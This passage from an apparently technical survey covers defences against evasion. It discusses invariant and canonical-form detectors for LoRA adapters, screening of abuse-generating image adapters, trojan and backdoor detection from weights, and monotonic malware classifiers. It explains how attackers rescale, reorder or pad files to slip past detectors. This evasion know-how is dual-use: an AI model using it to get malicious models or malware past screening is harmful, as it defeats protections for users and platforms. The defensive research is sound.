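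Equal singular values cause another tie. The matrix with 1.01 and 1.00 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the leading direction (1, 0). Raising the second diagonal entry by 0.02 rotates the leading direction by 90 degrees, to (0, 1).

These jumps do not break invariance to exact rewriting if the defender resolves ties consistently, because every version of a file still reaches the same canonical form. But an attacker can combine a listed transformation with a small unlisted change, which can push the file across a jump to a canonical form unlike anything in the training data. The defender can check for this by adding slight noise to known items and measuring how far their canonical forms move.

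A tie-breaking rule can also depend on something else the attacker controls. Gandikota and colleagues align a three-dimensional object by its main axes and use the first point in the list to fix the direction of each axis. This works against rotation, but an attacker who can also reorder the points can reverse an axis by putting a different point first.

### Computing only invariant features

The defender can also train the detector only on features that the transformation leaves unchanged. She picks a function φ with φ(g(x)) = φ(x) for every g in the group, and trains any ordinary model on φ(x) alone.

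For an adapter, the simplest choice of φ is the product BA. It keeps everything the model uses from the file, but it turns 65,536 numbers per layer into 16.8 million. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) tried this method alongside others on adapters for language models of up to 175 billion parameters, and it ran out of memory on the largest.

The singular values of the update are a much smaller set of features, with only r numbers per layer, but they discard all the directions. Replacing B with −B reverses the update without changing its singular values, which can turn a useful adapter into one that ruins the model. A detector that uses only singular values must give both adapters the same score. Invariant features typically fail in this way, when two items with different labels have identical features and no later training can separate them.

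Some invariant features describe a model's behaviour instead of its file. The defender can run a fixed set of inputs through each model and record the activations in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The entries of XXᵀ are the inner products of the activations for every pair of inputs. Reordering the neurons multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, and (XP)(XP)ᵀ = XXᵀ because PPᵀ is the identity. Multiplying all activations by a constant c multiplies XXᵀ by c², and dividing the matrix by its norm removes this factor. *REEF* (2024), a method for recognising copies of language models, compares centred matrices of this kind from two models. Reordering the neurons or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't affect the comparison, but scaling each neuron by a different factor still changes XXᵀ. The defender also has to run both models, and she may not want to run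 a suspect file.

### Tying weights

The remaining method builds the invariance into the layers of the detector. For items that an attacker can reorder, such as a list of neurons x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>, a common design is

$$F(x) = \rho\big(\phi(x_1) + \phi(x_2) + \dots + \phi(x_n)\big)$$

where φ and ρ are small trained networks. Every neuron goes through the same φ with the same weights, and a sum does not depend on order. An unrestricted network would have separate weights for each position in the list, and so could learn to treat the third neuron differently from the fourth. Tying those weights together removes the possibility.

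Putterman and colleagues do this for LoRA adapters in a network called GLNet. Its layers multiply B on the left by a trained matrix Φ and A on the right by a trained matrix Ψ. If the attacker has inserted G, it passes through both and cancels when the network multiplies the results:

$$(\Phi B G)(G^{-1} A \Psi) = \Phi B A \Psi$$

Layers like these are equivariant, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way, so nothing is lost before the final step removes G. Φ ties the weights by applying the same ones to every column of B. An unrestricted linear layer that shrinks B from 4,096 × 8 to 32 × 8 has about 8.4 million weights, while the tied version has 131,072. Putterman and colleagues prove that every linear layer with this equivariance has the tied form. The product of the shrunken matrices is only 32 × 32, so GLNet avoids the memory problem of the full BA.

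The main drawback is the extra design work, because standard components often break the equivariance. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative entries with zero, fails even for G = −1, because it turns −3 into 0 but leaves 3 unchanged. Putterman and colleagues use a substitute that multiplies each row by a factor computed from BA, though they often found that a single linear layer was enough and left the substitute out. Mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, since a network with one step that breaks the equivariance still trains normally. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that several earlier networks for reading weights first normalise or otherwise transform their inputs in ways that generally do not preserve the rescaling symmetry.

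### Comparisons on the same adapters

Putterman and colleagues tested the alternatives on image-model adapters. They trained 3,900 adapters on photographs of one celebrity each, and 2,046 on different mixtures of ten kinds of image. They then trained networks to infer from the weights five facial attributes in the training images, which of the ten kinds were present, and how many were. One of their methods rotates or reflects each adapter to match a fixed template as closely as possible. Rotations and reflections are only a small part of the set of invertible matrices.

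| What the network receives | Covers which G | Facial attributes | Kinds of image | Number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw B and A | none | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% |
| B and A turned to match a template | rotations and reflections | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% |
| Singular values | all | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% |
| The product BA | all | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% |
| B and A, through tied layers (GLNet) | all | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% |

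The singular values did poorly on two tasks but best by a wide margin on the third. Discarding the directions apparently helped the network count the kinds, because their number affects the strength of the update and the other methods had more irrelevant detail to fit.

A defender should be wary of the method in the template row. It trails GLNet by only 4.1 percentage points on facial attributes, but it would not stop the attack in the rank-one example. Rotating or reflecting a single number can only multiply it by 1 or −1, so 10B would still be ten times too long after alignment. This weakness did not affect the measured accuracy because nobody had rescaled the adapters. A method can score well on honest files by handling the variation that arises in training, even if it cannot handle the variation an attacker would add.

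Han and colleagues compared their canonical form with GLNet and with three standard encoders that read the raw matrices, using three larger collections of adapters. The first has 20,000 language-model adapters, each trained on one short text, with 28 emotions as possible labels. The second has 10,177 adapters, each trained on photographs of one person, with 40 attributes. The third has 11,788 adapters, each trained on one photograph of a bird, with 312 attributes. They report AUROC, the probability that a random adapter with an attribute gets a higher score than a random adapter without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

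| Encoder | Emotions in text | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network on raw B and A | 0.494 | 0.516 | 0.478 |
| Convolutional network on raw B and A | 0.518 | 0.607 | 0.502 |
| Vision transformer on raw B and A | 0.498 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| GLNet | 0.478 | 0.895 | 0.698 |
| W2T (canonical form) | 0.613 | 0.896 | 0.737 |

On faces and birds, both methods with built-in invariance far outperformed the raw encoders, and the two were nearly equal on faces. On emotions, GLNet scored lower than all three raw encoders, which were close to guessing. Invariance stops irrelevant differences from affecting the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the network finds the relevant ones. A single short text may also leave little trace in the weights, since even W2T reached just 0.613.

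Two further experiments link W2T's advantage to the canonical form. When Han and colleagues gave W2T the raw matrices instead, its performance on faces dropped almost to the level of the raw encoders. They also rewrote adapters with random matrices G of increasing strength, 30 at each level. W2T's internal representation and predictions changed little with the canonical form but sharply without it.

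These tests measure attribute prediction, not evasion. The random rewriting shows that the cancellation works on a real computer, but the tests included no attacker who chose the changes to mislead the detector or altered the update itself. A defender also cannot work out from an AUROC for bird features what share of malicious adapters she would catch at a fixed false positive rate.

### Screening image-model adapters by direction

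The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has applied this approach to detecting adapters that generate child sexual abuse material. A website cannot test a suspect file by generating images, because the output may be illegal, or rely on the file's description, because the uploader wrote it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, July 2026) proposes screening the weights by their leading left singular direction, the quantity that stayed at (0.6, 0.8) in the example.

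They trained no harmful adapters and used no abusive images. Their main collection contains 957 adapters for harmless subjects such as birds, textures, landscapes and synthetic faces of different apparent ages. Apparent age is a legal stand-in for the property a real screen would need to recognise. For each adapter, they take the leading direction in each of 16 of the model's matrices, join these into a list of 12,480 numbers, and train a simple classifier on it.

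The left direction describes what the adapter adds to the model's internal state, and the right direction describes the cue that makes it do so. When used to sort the adapters into seven subjects, the left direction reached an AUROC of 0.979, the right direction 0.822, and the norms of the updates 0.850. Most of the useful information therefore lies in a feature that does not depend on how the file splits the update into B and A, or on the update's overall strength. Ignoring strength is reasonable here because anyone who downloads a weakened adapter can scale it back up.

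Africa and colleagues then altered adapters trained on faces and scored them with a detector that had seen only unaltered ones.

| Change to the adapter | AUROC for apparent age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Multiplying the update by 0.25 or 4 | 0.992 |
| Storing the weights with 16-bit or 8-bit precision | 0.992 |
| Storing the weights with 4-bit precision | 0.990 |
| Adding noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
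| Adding noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |

The rescaling result follows from algebra, because multiplying a matrix by a constant multiplies its singular values and leaves its directions alone. Noise and lower precision do move the directions, so those results are measurements without a guarantee behind them. A bound in the study's appendix explains when to expect stability. Let the gap γ be the difference between the two largest singular values, and let ε be the size of the change, measured as its own largest singular value. If ε is less than half of γ, the leading direction turns by an angle θ with

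$$\sin \theta \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

Small changes barely turn the leading direction when the gap between the two values is wide, but the bound is not very informative when the gap is narrow. If the two values are equal, there is no unique leading direction. Canonical forms have the same problem with ties, and using a feature instead does not remove it.

AUROC fell from 1.00 for 60 adapters that had learned to produce a given age group without a trigger to 0.83 for 60 that produced it only in response to a rare trigger word. Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5 however many groups there are, and the control experiment that Africa and colleagues ran with shuffled labels gave 0.50. The signal is real, but they overstate it by comparing the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, which they chose because there were three age groups.

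They also found two other evasion techniques that were moderately effective, but withheld the details to avoid helping uploaders. The published results therefore make the detector look more robust than it is. The work is also limited because each adapter had only one subject, each base model needed its own detector, and success with harmless stand-ins does not guarantee success with the real target.

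An age detector applied to 627 adapters for subjects other than faces never assigned one to an age group with more than 70% confidence. A website would still need to know the detector's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate before using it, since nearly all uploads are harmless.

### Reordered and rescaled neurons

Whole networks have reversible transformations too. Reordering the neurons in a layer is one, and the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted input, can add others. ReLU outputs the larger of its input and zero, so for any positive a,

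$$\max(0, a x) = a \max(0, x)$$

An attacker can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a factor a and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing what the network computes. With tanh and sine activations, this works only for a = −1.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built ScaleGMN, a weight-reading network that is invariant to both reordering and these scalings. They compared it with networks that had built-in invariance only to reordering, with and without augmentation for scaling. In the sign-flip test, each input network used sine activations and stored one picture of a clothing item, and the task was to name it. In the positive-scaling test, the inputs were ReLU image classifiers, and the task was to rank them by accuracy. Kendall's τ measures how well the predicted ranking matches the true one, with 1 for a perfect match.

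| Network | Sign flips: accuracy | With augmentation | Positive scaling: Kendall's τ | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFN-NP | 68.2% | 70.3% | 0.919 | 0.847 |
| NFN-HNP | 68.9% | 70.2% | 0.927 | 0.891 |
| NG-GNN | 68.0% | 72.0% | 0.901 | 0.886 |
| ScaleGMN (scaling built in) | 80.5% | not needed | 0.928 | not needed |

Augmentation helped with sign flips, where each neuron has only two settings, but the augmented networks still trailed ScaleGMN by more than eight percentage points. With positive scaling, augmentation made all three networks worse, even though Kalogeropoulos and colleagues had tuned the distribution of scale factors. They note that no distribution can cover an unbounded range.

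Built-in invariance may gain little when nobody exploits the transformation. On the ranking task in the same table, ScaleGMN scored 0.9276 and the best ordinary network, without augmentation, scored 0.9270. All the classifiers came from normal training, so extreme scalings were presumably rare. The comparison does not test how the ordinary network would cope with an attacker who deliberately rescales neurons, and neither task involved finding malicious models.

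Trojan detection is one area where this kind of invariance has been built in. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a model and activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) train a linear classifier on the weights of clean and poisoned models. Reordering a model's neurons interferes with this classifier, because the same position in two files may then hold unrelated weights. They therefore flatten each weight matrix or other block of weights into one list and sort it, so that neuron order no longer affects the input.

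Sorting the weights keeps every value but discards every position, which removes more information than invariance to reordering neurons requires. The matrix with rows (3, 6) and (4, 8) becomes 3, 4, 6, 8, and so do the 23 other arrangements of those four numbers. If each row belongs to one neuron, only one of those 23 comes from reordering neurons, and the rest generally belong to networks that compute something else. Whether sorting is worthwhile depends on how the models were produced.

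| Model and task | Starting point | AUROC unsorted | AUROC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 photographs | random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | pre-trained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
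| ResNet, street scenes | pre-trained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | pre-trained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Models trained from random weights end up with their neurons in arbitrary order, and sorting the neurons brought large gains in most cases. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model largely keep its neuron order, so a neuron's position carries information that sorting destroys. The size of that loss is uncertain because the sorted and unsorted detectors both scored 0.99 on the public leaderboard for the street-scene models.

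On these figures, a defender would do better to leave fine-tuned models unsorted, but only if the attacker has not shuffled their neurons before uploading them. Shuffling would cause the same misalignment found in models trained from random weights, where the unsorted detector did no better than guessing on two of four tasks. Huster and colleagues did not test deliberate shuffling. Instead of sorting, the defender could try to preserve the neurons' positions by matching each neuron to its counterpart in the pre-trained model. Huster and colleagues tried aligning models before detection, but this did not reliably beat sorting.

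Sorting also fails to undo rescaling, because multiplying a neuron's weights by 10 changes the sorted list. For a ReLU network, the defender can remove the scale factors before sorting. Working from the input towards the output, she divides each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by their joint length and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number. This cancels the attacker's factor. Neurons whose incoming weights and bias are all zero need a separate rule, since their length is zero.

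Invariance did not help in one round of the US government's TrojAI competition, where the test models had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models. The detector scored 0.52 unsorted and 0.53 sorted. In a milder experiment with small clothing classifiers, Huster and colleagues trained on one trigger pattern and tested on another. Sorting raised AUROC from 0.45–0.63 to 0.83–1.00, so some signs of poisoning do carry over to a new trigger once the weights are comparable.

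The programme behind the competition also funded a team at SRI, a research institute, to develop detectors that learn invariant features end to end. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis in general is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has a set of reference models. It was considerably less effective on large, complex models, because the traces of a trojan became statistically insignificant. As the models in the competition grew, trigger inversion was more successful. This method searches for an input that activates the hidden behaviour, and it needs far more computation than weight analysis.

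## Detectors for changes an attacker can make in one direction only

When an attacker can change features in only one direction, such as by adding code to a malicious program, the defender can use a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when a feature's value increases. This guarantee is weaker than exact invariance, but it is enough to stop the attacker from using such changes to evade detection.

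### Why limits on size do not help

Defences for images usually assume small changes, because a person has to recognise the result. A malicious program only has to run and do its harm, so the attacker can add as many bytes as he likes. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, added an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious Windows files and filled it with bytes chosen to mislead the detector MalConv, and 95.4% of the files then passed as harmless. A simpler detector, which checks for particular six-byte sequences, missed every file after they appended the 41 sequences it most strongly associated with harmless programs.

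Some defences guarantee a verdict only within a certain distance of the original file. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026), for example, adds random noise to a file's features and estimates how much change the verdict can withstand. An attacker who can add to the file without limit can exceed that distance. Large changes are a risk for the attacker, however, because extensive rewriting can reveal which technique he used, as Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*. But a defender can learn to recognise a technique only if she has examples of its output.

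### An ordering on programs

Gimenez and colleagues describe an attacker by what he can do, not by how much he does. If M is the list of transformations available to him, they write

P ⪯ P′

when some sequence of transformations from M turns program P into program P′. The sequence can have any length, including zero, so P ⪯ P always holds. If P can become P′ and P′ can become P″, then P can become P″. Many pairs have no order, since an attacker cannot turn a calculator into a text editor by adding unused sections. Other pairs are ordered both ways, such as two copies of a program that differ only in their section names.

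Let φ(P) be the list of features that the defender extracts from P, f the detector and τ its threshold. Their definition of robustness, that a flagged program stays flagged, then becomes: whenever P ⪯ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

The definition allows the score to move, and it allows a harmless program to become a flagged one.

Two conditions are enough to make a detector robust. No change in M may lower any feature, and f must be monotonic. The proof takes four steps:

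1. Suppose the detector flags P, so f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, and the attacker turns P into P′.
2. None of his changes lowers a feature, so every entry of φ(P′) is at least as large as the same entry of φ(P).
3. Because f is monotonic, f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)).
4. Therefore f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ, and the detector also flags P′.

The proof does not depend on the number or size of the changes, or on what the attacker knows, so the guarantee holds even if he has a copy of the detector.

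The drawback of a monotonic detector is that it cannot treat the presence of a harmless feature as evidence that a program is legitimate. Suppose an ordinary detector adds 3 points for each import typical of malware, subtracts 1 for each import typical of harmless software, and flags programs with at least 5 points. A malicious program with four suspicious imports and two harmless ones scores 10. If the attacker adds six more harmless imports, the score falls to 4 and the program is not flagged. A monotonic detector cannot subtract points for harmless imports, so the program scores at least 12 before and after the change. But it also has to flag a legitimate program with the same four suspicious imports, however many harmless ones that program has.

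Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector that works on suitably reprocessed features. Their proof ranks programs by score and assumes that no listed change lowers the score. Their definition of robustness requires less, since it allows a score to fall from 0.9 to 0.6 if the threshold is 0.5. The result still holds for verdicts, because the detector's own verdict can serve as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. By the definition of robustness, no listed change lowers this feature, and the rule "flag if the feature is 1" is monotonic.

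A defender who wants the guarantee therefore loses nothing by considering only monotonic detectors, as long as she can choose the features freely, but the converse does not help her find good features.

### Choosing features by direction

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose their features by hand, based on the direction in which an attacker could easily change each one. Every feature was a yes-or-no fact about a program. They discarded features that an attacker could switch both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts. If an attacker could only switch a feature off, they reversed it. For example, an attacker can remove Microsoft's digital signature from a file but presumably cannot obtain one for malware, so they set the feature to 1 when the signature was missing.

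They kept other features usable by merging them. A program can load a library function when it starts or later while running, and an attacker can easily swap one method for the other, so they used a single feature that recorded either. Another merged feature recorded whether the program used any packer, since switching between packers is easy but giving up packing has drawbacks for the attacker. They kept eight of 13 categories of features.

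*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to the log of a running program. A new line can never lower the score, so an attacker can't cancel earlier evidence by adding harmless-looking activity.

Features that are proportions break the first condition of the proof even when the attacker only adds content. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes a histogram of the characters in a program's readable text. Suppose 100 of that text's 1,000 characters are percent signs. If the attacker adds 1,000 other characters, there are still 100 percent signs, but their share falls from 10% to 5%. A monotonic detector that treats a high share as suspicious may then lower its score, which would not happen if it used the raw count. *Against All Odds* (2020), which describes the winning defence in an evasion competition, gives the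 same warning about normalised features.

### Learning which features to add together

Replacing one system function with an equivalent, such as CreateFile with CreateFileEx, also lowers a feature. If a program calls CreateFile three times and never calls CreateFileEx, one replacement changes its counts from (3, 0) to (2, 1). The difference, (−1, +1), is the perturbation vector of this change.

Suppose the defender replaces the two counts with a weighted sum, a times the CreateFile count plus b times the CreateFileEx count. Replacing a CreateFile call with a CreateFileEx call changes the sum by b − a, and the reverse changes it by a − b. Both changes are non-negative only if a = b, which gives the merged count from the earlier list of defences. Adding a call to either function then changes the sum by a, so a must not be negative.

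Gimenez and colleagues built a network called ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation) that learns such sums from examples. Training requires pairs of programs, one before an attack and one after, to calculate perturbation vectors. The network's first layer, L, computes weighted sums of the features, and the remaining layers are monotonic. Training penalises wrong verdicts, unnecessary mixing of features, and any perturbation vector δ for which L(δ) has a negative entry.

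The first layer has no constant term and no activation function, so it treats a chain of changes as the sum of its parts. If the attacker makes n changes with perturbation vectors δ<sub>1</sub>, …, δ<sub>n</sub>, then

$$L(\varphi(P')) - L(\varphi(P)) = L(\delta_1) + L(\delta_2) + \dots + L(\delta_n)$$

When no term on the right has a negative entry, no output of the first layer decreases, so the monotonic layers above cannot lower the score. Examples of single changes therefore cover every combination of those changes.

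This argument holds only if the set of possible perturbation vectors is finite and training includes all of them. A substitution changes the counts by the same amount in every program, but adding 1,000 characters changes a histogram more in a small program than in a large one. The first layer may map the vector of an attack missing from the examples to a negative number. Training only penalises negative outputs, so some may remain even for attacks in the examples. For these reasons, Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically robust and do not claim a certificate for it.

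They compared ERDALT with a simpler method, perturbation-vector feature selection, which discards every feature whose value fell in at least one example and trains an ordinary or monotonic model on the rest. This method would drop the CreateFile count because the substitution lowers it, whereas ERDALT can keep the information as part of a sum. In one category of EMBER features, feature selection kept none of the features, while ERDALT used 84.9% of them.

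### The malware experiments

Gimenez and colleagues trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs. They measured AUROC on 55,000 malicious programs from families absent from training and 4,611 harmless ones. To measure robustness, they took 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught and ran eight automated attacks on each, for up to 60 seconds per attack. The attacks kept the programs working and used only the detector's output. Robustness is the share of the 200 programs that none of the eight attacks stopped the detector from classifying as malicious.

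They began without any special defence and compared EMBER with 40 features they picked because an attacker without source code would struggle to lower their values. These include the number of sections and the number of imported functions.

| Detector | AUROC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features | AUROC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.899 | 100% | 0.916 | 82.0% |
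| Monotonic neural network | 0.690 | 100% | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.923 | 99.0% | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 0.762 | 100% | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 98.5% | 0.962 | 81.0% |

On EMBER, the monotonic network was less robust than the ordinary one (71.5% against 82.0%, a difference of 21 programs in 200). When an attacker can lower the features, a monotonic detector has no guarantee, and the constraint may even help the attacker, because lowering a feature can never raise a monotonic score but may raise an ordinary network's. For the trees, the difference was three programs, too few to mean much.

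On the 40 chosen features, both monotonic detectors resisted every attack, as the proof predicts, but both lost accuracy. The network's AUROC fell from 0.899 to 0.690. This is probably because many of these features grow with program size, so a monotonic detector has to rate large legitimate software as at least as suspicious as small malware with lower counts.

The ordinary network also resisted every attack on these features, so the constraint brought no measurable gain in this test. It lowers accuracy but protects against attacks outside the test. Even with no successful evasions among 200 programs, the true evasion rate could be about 1.5%, and an attacker with more than 60 seconds might do better.

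Next, they gave each defence the same 1,033 attack examples and tested it on EMBER. One defence was adversarial training, which here means adding the examples to the training data.

| Defence | Model | AUROC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Random forest | 0.952 | 100% |
| Feature selection | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.938 | 100% |
| Feature selection | Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 0.867 | 100% |
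| Adversarial training | Random forest | 0.976 | about 95% |
| Adversarial training | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.976 | about 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 0.855 | 100% |

Adversarial training did not reduce AUROC, but about one program in twenty still evaded detection. Feature selection with a random forest stopped every attack and lowered AUROC only slightly, so it is the most attractive option in the table for a defender who expects only these attacks. But of the three feature-selection detectors, only the monotonic one has a proof of robustness, and it covers only attacks that never lower the selected features. In the two ordinary models, a rise in a feature could still lower the score.

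ERDALT matched adversarial training on robustness but had a lower AUROC, although the comparison also involves different kinds of model. Its two parts worked better together than alone. The ordinary network's robustness rose from 82.0% to 91.0% with the first layer alone, fell to 71.5% with the monotonic constraint alone, and reached 96.0% with both. Gimenez and colleagues did not report a test that left one type of attack out of the examples, so the experiments do not show how quickly the learned defences fail on an unfamiliar attack.

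### Networks that are only partly monotonic

The simplest way to make a neural network monotonic is to forbid negative weights. Fleshman and colleagues did this by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. If the network's inputs and activation functions also meet the condition for monotonicity, adding features cannot lower its output. Penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them seems to work less well. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) reports a false positive rate of 0.75% and a miss rate of 6.29% with the strict ban, and worse results on every measure with the penalty.

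The ban reduced the evasion rate for MalConv from 95.4% to 0.6%, and accuracy on unaltered files from 94.1% to 89.4%. Fleshman and colleagues had expected an evasion rate of zero and traced the remaining evasions to padding. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special end-of-file value. Malware in the training data was usually smaller than harmless software, so the network had learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. When the attacker added a section, even one of random bytes, it replaced some of the padding and so made the file look less suspicious. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the network to represent the padding value as zero.

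They also tested spam filters, which attackers have long evaded by adding "good words" from ordinary email. Adding seven words got every spam message in one collection past an ordinary filter, and four were enough in another. Restricting the filter to non-negative weights stopped the attack completely but cut accuracy from 96.5% to 82.6% on the first collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the second.

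Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021), in *Mal2GCN*, found that the non-negative MalConv as a whole is not monotonic, because its first layer looks up eight numbers for each byte, and these need not increase with the byte's value. Their alternative, Mal2GCN, counts the system functions and text strings in each part of a program and combines the counts according to which parts call each other. They then took the source code of one malware tool, inserted harmless-looking code that never runs, and compiled 2,000 versions.

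| Training method | Caught by MalConv | Caught by Mal2GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.15% | 40.05% |
| Adversarial | 35.65% | 75.20% |
| Negative weights forbidden | 0.08% | 100% |

The table gives the share of versions that each detector caught. The constraint made both MalConv and the network on EMBER features worse. Kargarnovin and colleagues suspect that compiling the altered source changed bytes throughout the file, removing many of the sequences MalConv had relied on. Adding to the source code can change existing bytes as well as add new ones. Applying the constraint to only the final layers of Mal2GCN also reduced its detection rate, from 40.05% to 8.55%.

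Mal2GCN's perfect score comes from variants of a single program, and the guarantee behind it covers only code that an attacker adds inside existing functions. Mal2GCN averages its results over all the functions in a program, so an attacker could lower the average by adding new, nearly empty functions.

### Reducing the loss of accuracy

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce the cost by taking a maximum where most networks take a sum. Their detector for Android apps, MalSets, treats an app as a set S of text strings, such as requested permissions. An unrestricted network φ turns each string s into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest value at each position j:

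$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \varphi_j(s), \qquad f(S) = b + \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S), \quad w_j \ge 0$$

If the largest value at some position is 0.9, the attacker can add a hundred strings with lower values there without changing the maximum. Adding a string with a value of 0.95 raises the maximum, and the score either rises or stays the same. Since adding a string never lowers the maximum, only the weights w<sub>j</sub> need a constraint.

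Herzog and colleagues tested this on 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year of apps, then updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They measured F1, which combines the share of malware caught and the share of flags that are correct.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
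| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network that sums features | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
| Maximum over all strings (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

Each of the five attacks tested could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, but none evaded any of the monotonic detectors. Against the ordinary version of MalSets, the strongest attack succeeded for 96.5% of the malware the detector had caught. A neural network with non-negative weights only in its output layer did poorly on both detection and robustness, with an F1 of 17.5 and an evasion rate of 100%. The attacks used precomputed effects on features instead of building every altered app.

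Part of the advantage comes from using every string. A monotonic detector cannot flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all of the malicious app's features. This problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used only 10,000 strings, but 3% when it used all of them.

MalSets is the better choice only if attackers alter their malware often enough. When Herzog and colleagues altered all the malware and let the altered apps into the monthly updates, the ordinary version's F1 fell from 48.1 to 36.7. It fell to 30.3 when the attacker also made the apps look harmless enough to avoid selection for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4 throughout. Its guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes suspicious features or plants misleading examples in the training data.

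Other researchers have weakened the guarantee to preserve accuracy. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) criticises full monotonicity because it also makes harmless files look more suspicious as they grow. The paper requires only that malicious PDFs remain flagged after insertions into a limited number of the document's main branches. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) requires monotonicity for selected features and limits how far easily changed features can lower the score. If that limit is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, a file that scores 0.75 stays flagged whatever the attacker does to those features.

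### Running a monotonic detector beside an ordinary one

A defender can also run a monotonic detector alongside an ordinary one and flag a file if either does. Incer and colleagues tried this on programs that appeared after the training data. On average across five dates, their monotonic detector had a TPR of 61.9% at 1.0% FPR, compared with 74.6% at 0.9% FPR for an ordinary detector with all the features. When they combined the two, raising both thresholds to keep the total FPR near 1%, they caught 73% of malware. The monotonic detector alone caught 56%, and an attacker could not make those programs evade detection with the changes they listed. He might still succeed with the other 17%.

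Microsoft adopted this arrangement after reading their work. In late 2018, it added monotonic models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus and combined their scores with those of its ordinary models. The monotonic models caught less malware overall, but by Microsoft's count, one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that every other model missed.

Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates because some attackers had impersonated registered businesses and tricked certificate authorities into issuing them trusted certificates. The makers of the LockerGoga ransomware also signed their files. Incer and colleagues, by contrast, rely on a list of trusted signers, so their guarantee would fail if an attacker obtained a signature from any company on it.

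## Training on transformed samples

A monotonic detector gives no protection against JPEG compression, blur or resizing, because these can push an image's features in either direction. They also destroy detail permanently, so the defender usually can't reduce images to a canonical form. She can instead train the detector on transformed samples. This requires only a program that applies the transformation, but the result depends heavily on which samples she draws and which loss she minimises.

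### Choosing the samples

The defender first sets a range for each attack parameter. The range should end where any further change would ruin the item for the attacker. Samples beyond that point take up training time and can lower accuracy on ordinary items. PointNet, for example, lost most of its accuracy on items of normal size after training on a millionfold range of scales.

The defender then decides how often to draw each value within the range. Bouchacourt and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by training a network on ImageNet photographs with random crops, which covered 8% to 100% of the picture and were resized to the same dimensions. When they drew all crop areas equally often, the network classified 70.1% of the validation images correctly, compared with 63.5% without random crops. When they kept the range but drew mostly small crops, averaging about 16% of the picture,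 accuracy was 63.7%, so nearly all of the benefit disappeared. Their explanation is that the network needs variety to learn invariance, but also needs objects to look about as large in training as in testing.

An attacker can choose transformation settings that are rare in ordinary traffic. The defender therefore has to sample severe settings during training more often than they occur naturally, while keeping enough mild ones for the detector to work on normal items.

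Attackers can also combine transformations, for instance by blurring an image and then compressing it. Suppose the defender's list has five transformations, and each is either off or at one of ten strengths. That makes eleven settings per transformation, and the number of combinations that change the image is

$$11^5 - 1 = 161{,}050$$

Order matters too, since blurring before compression gives a different result from blurring after it. If each transformation can occur at most once but in any position, the number of distinct sequences rises to

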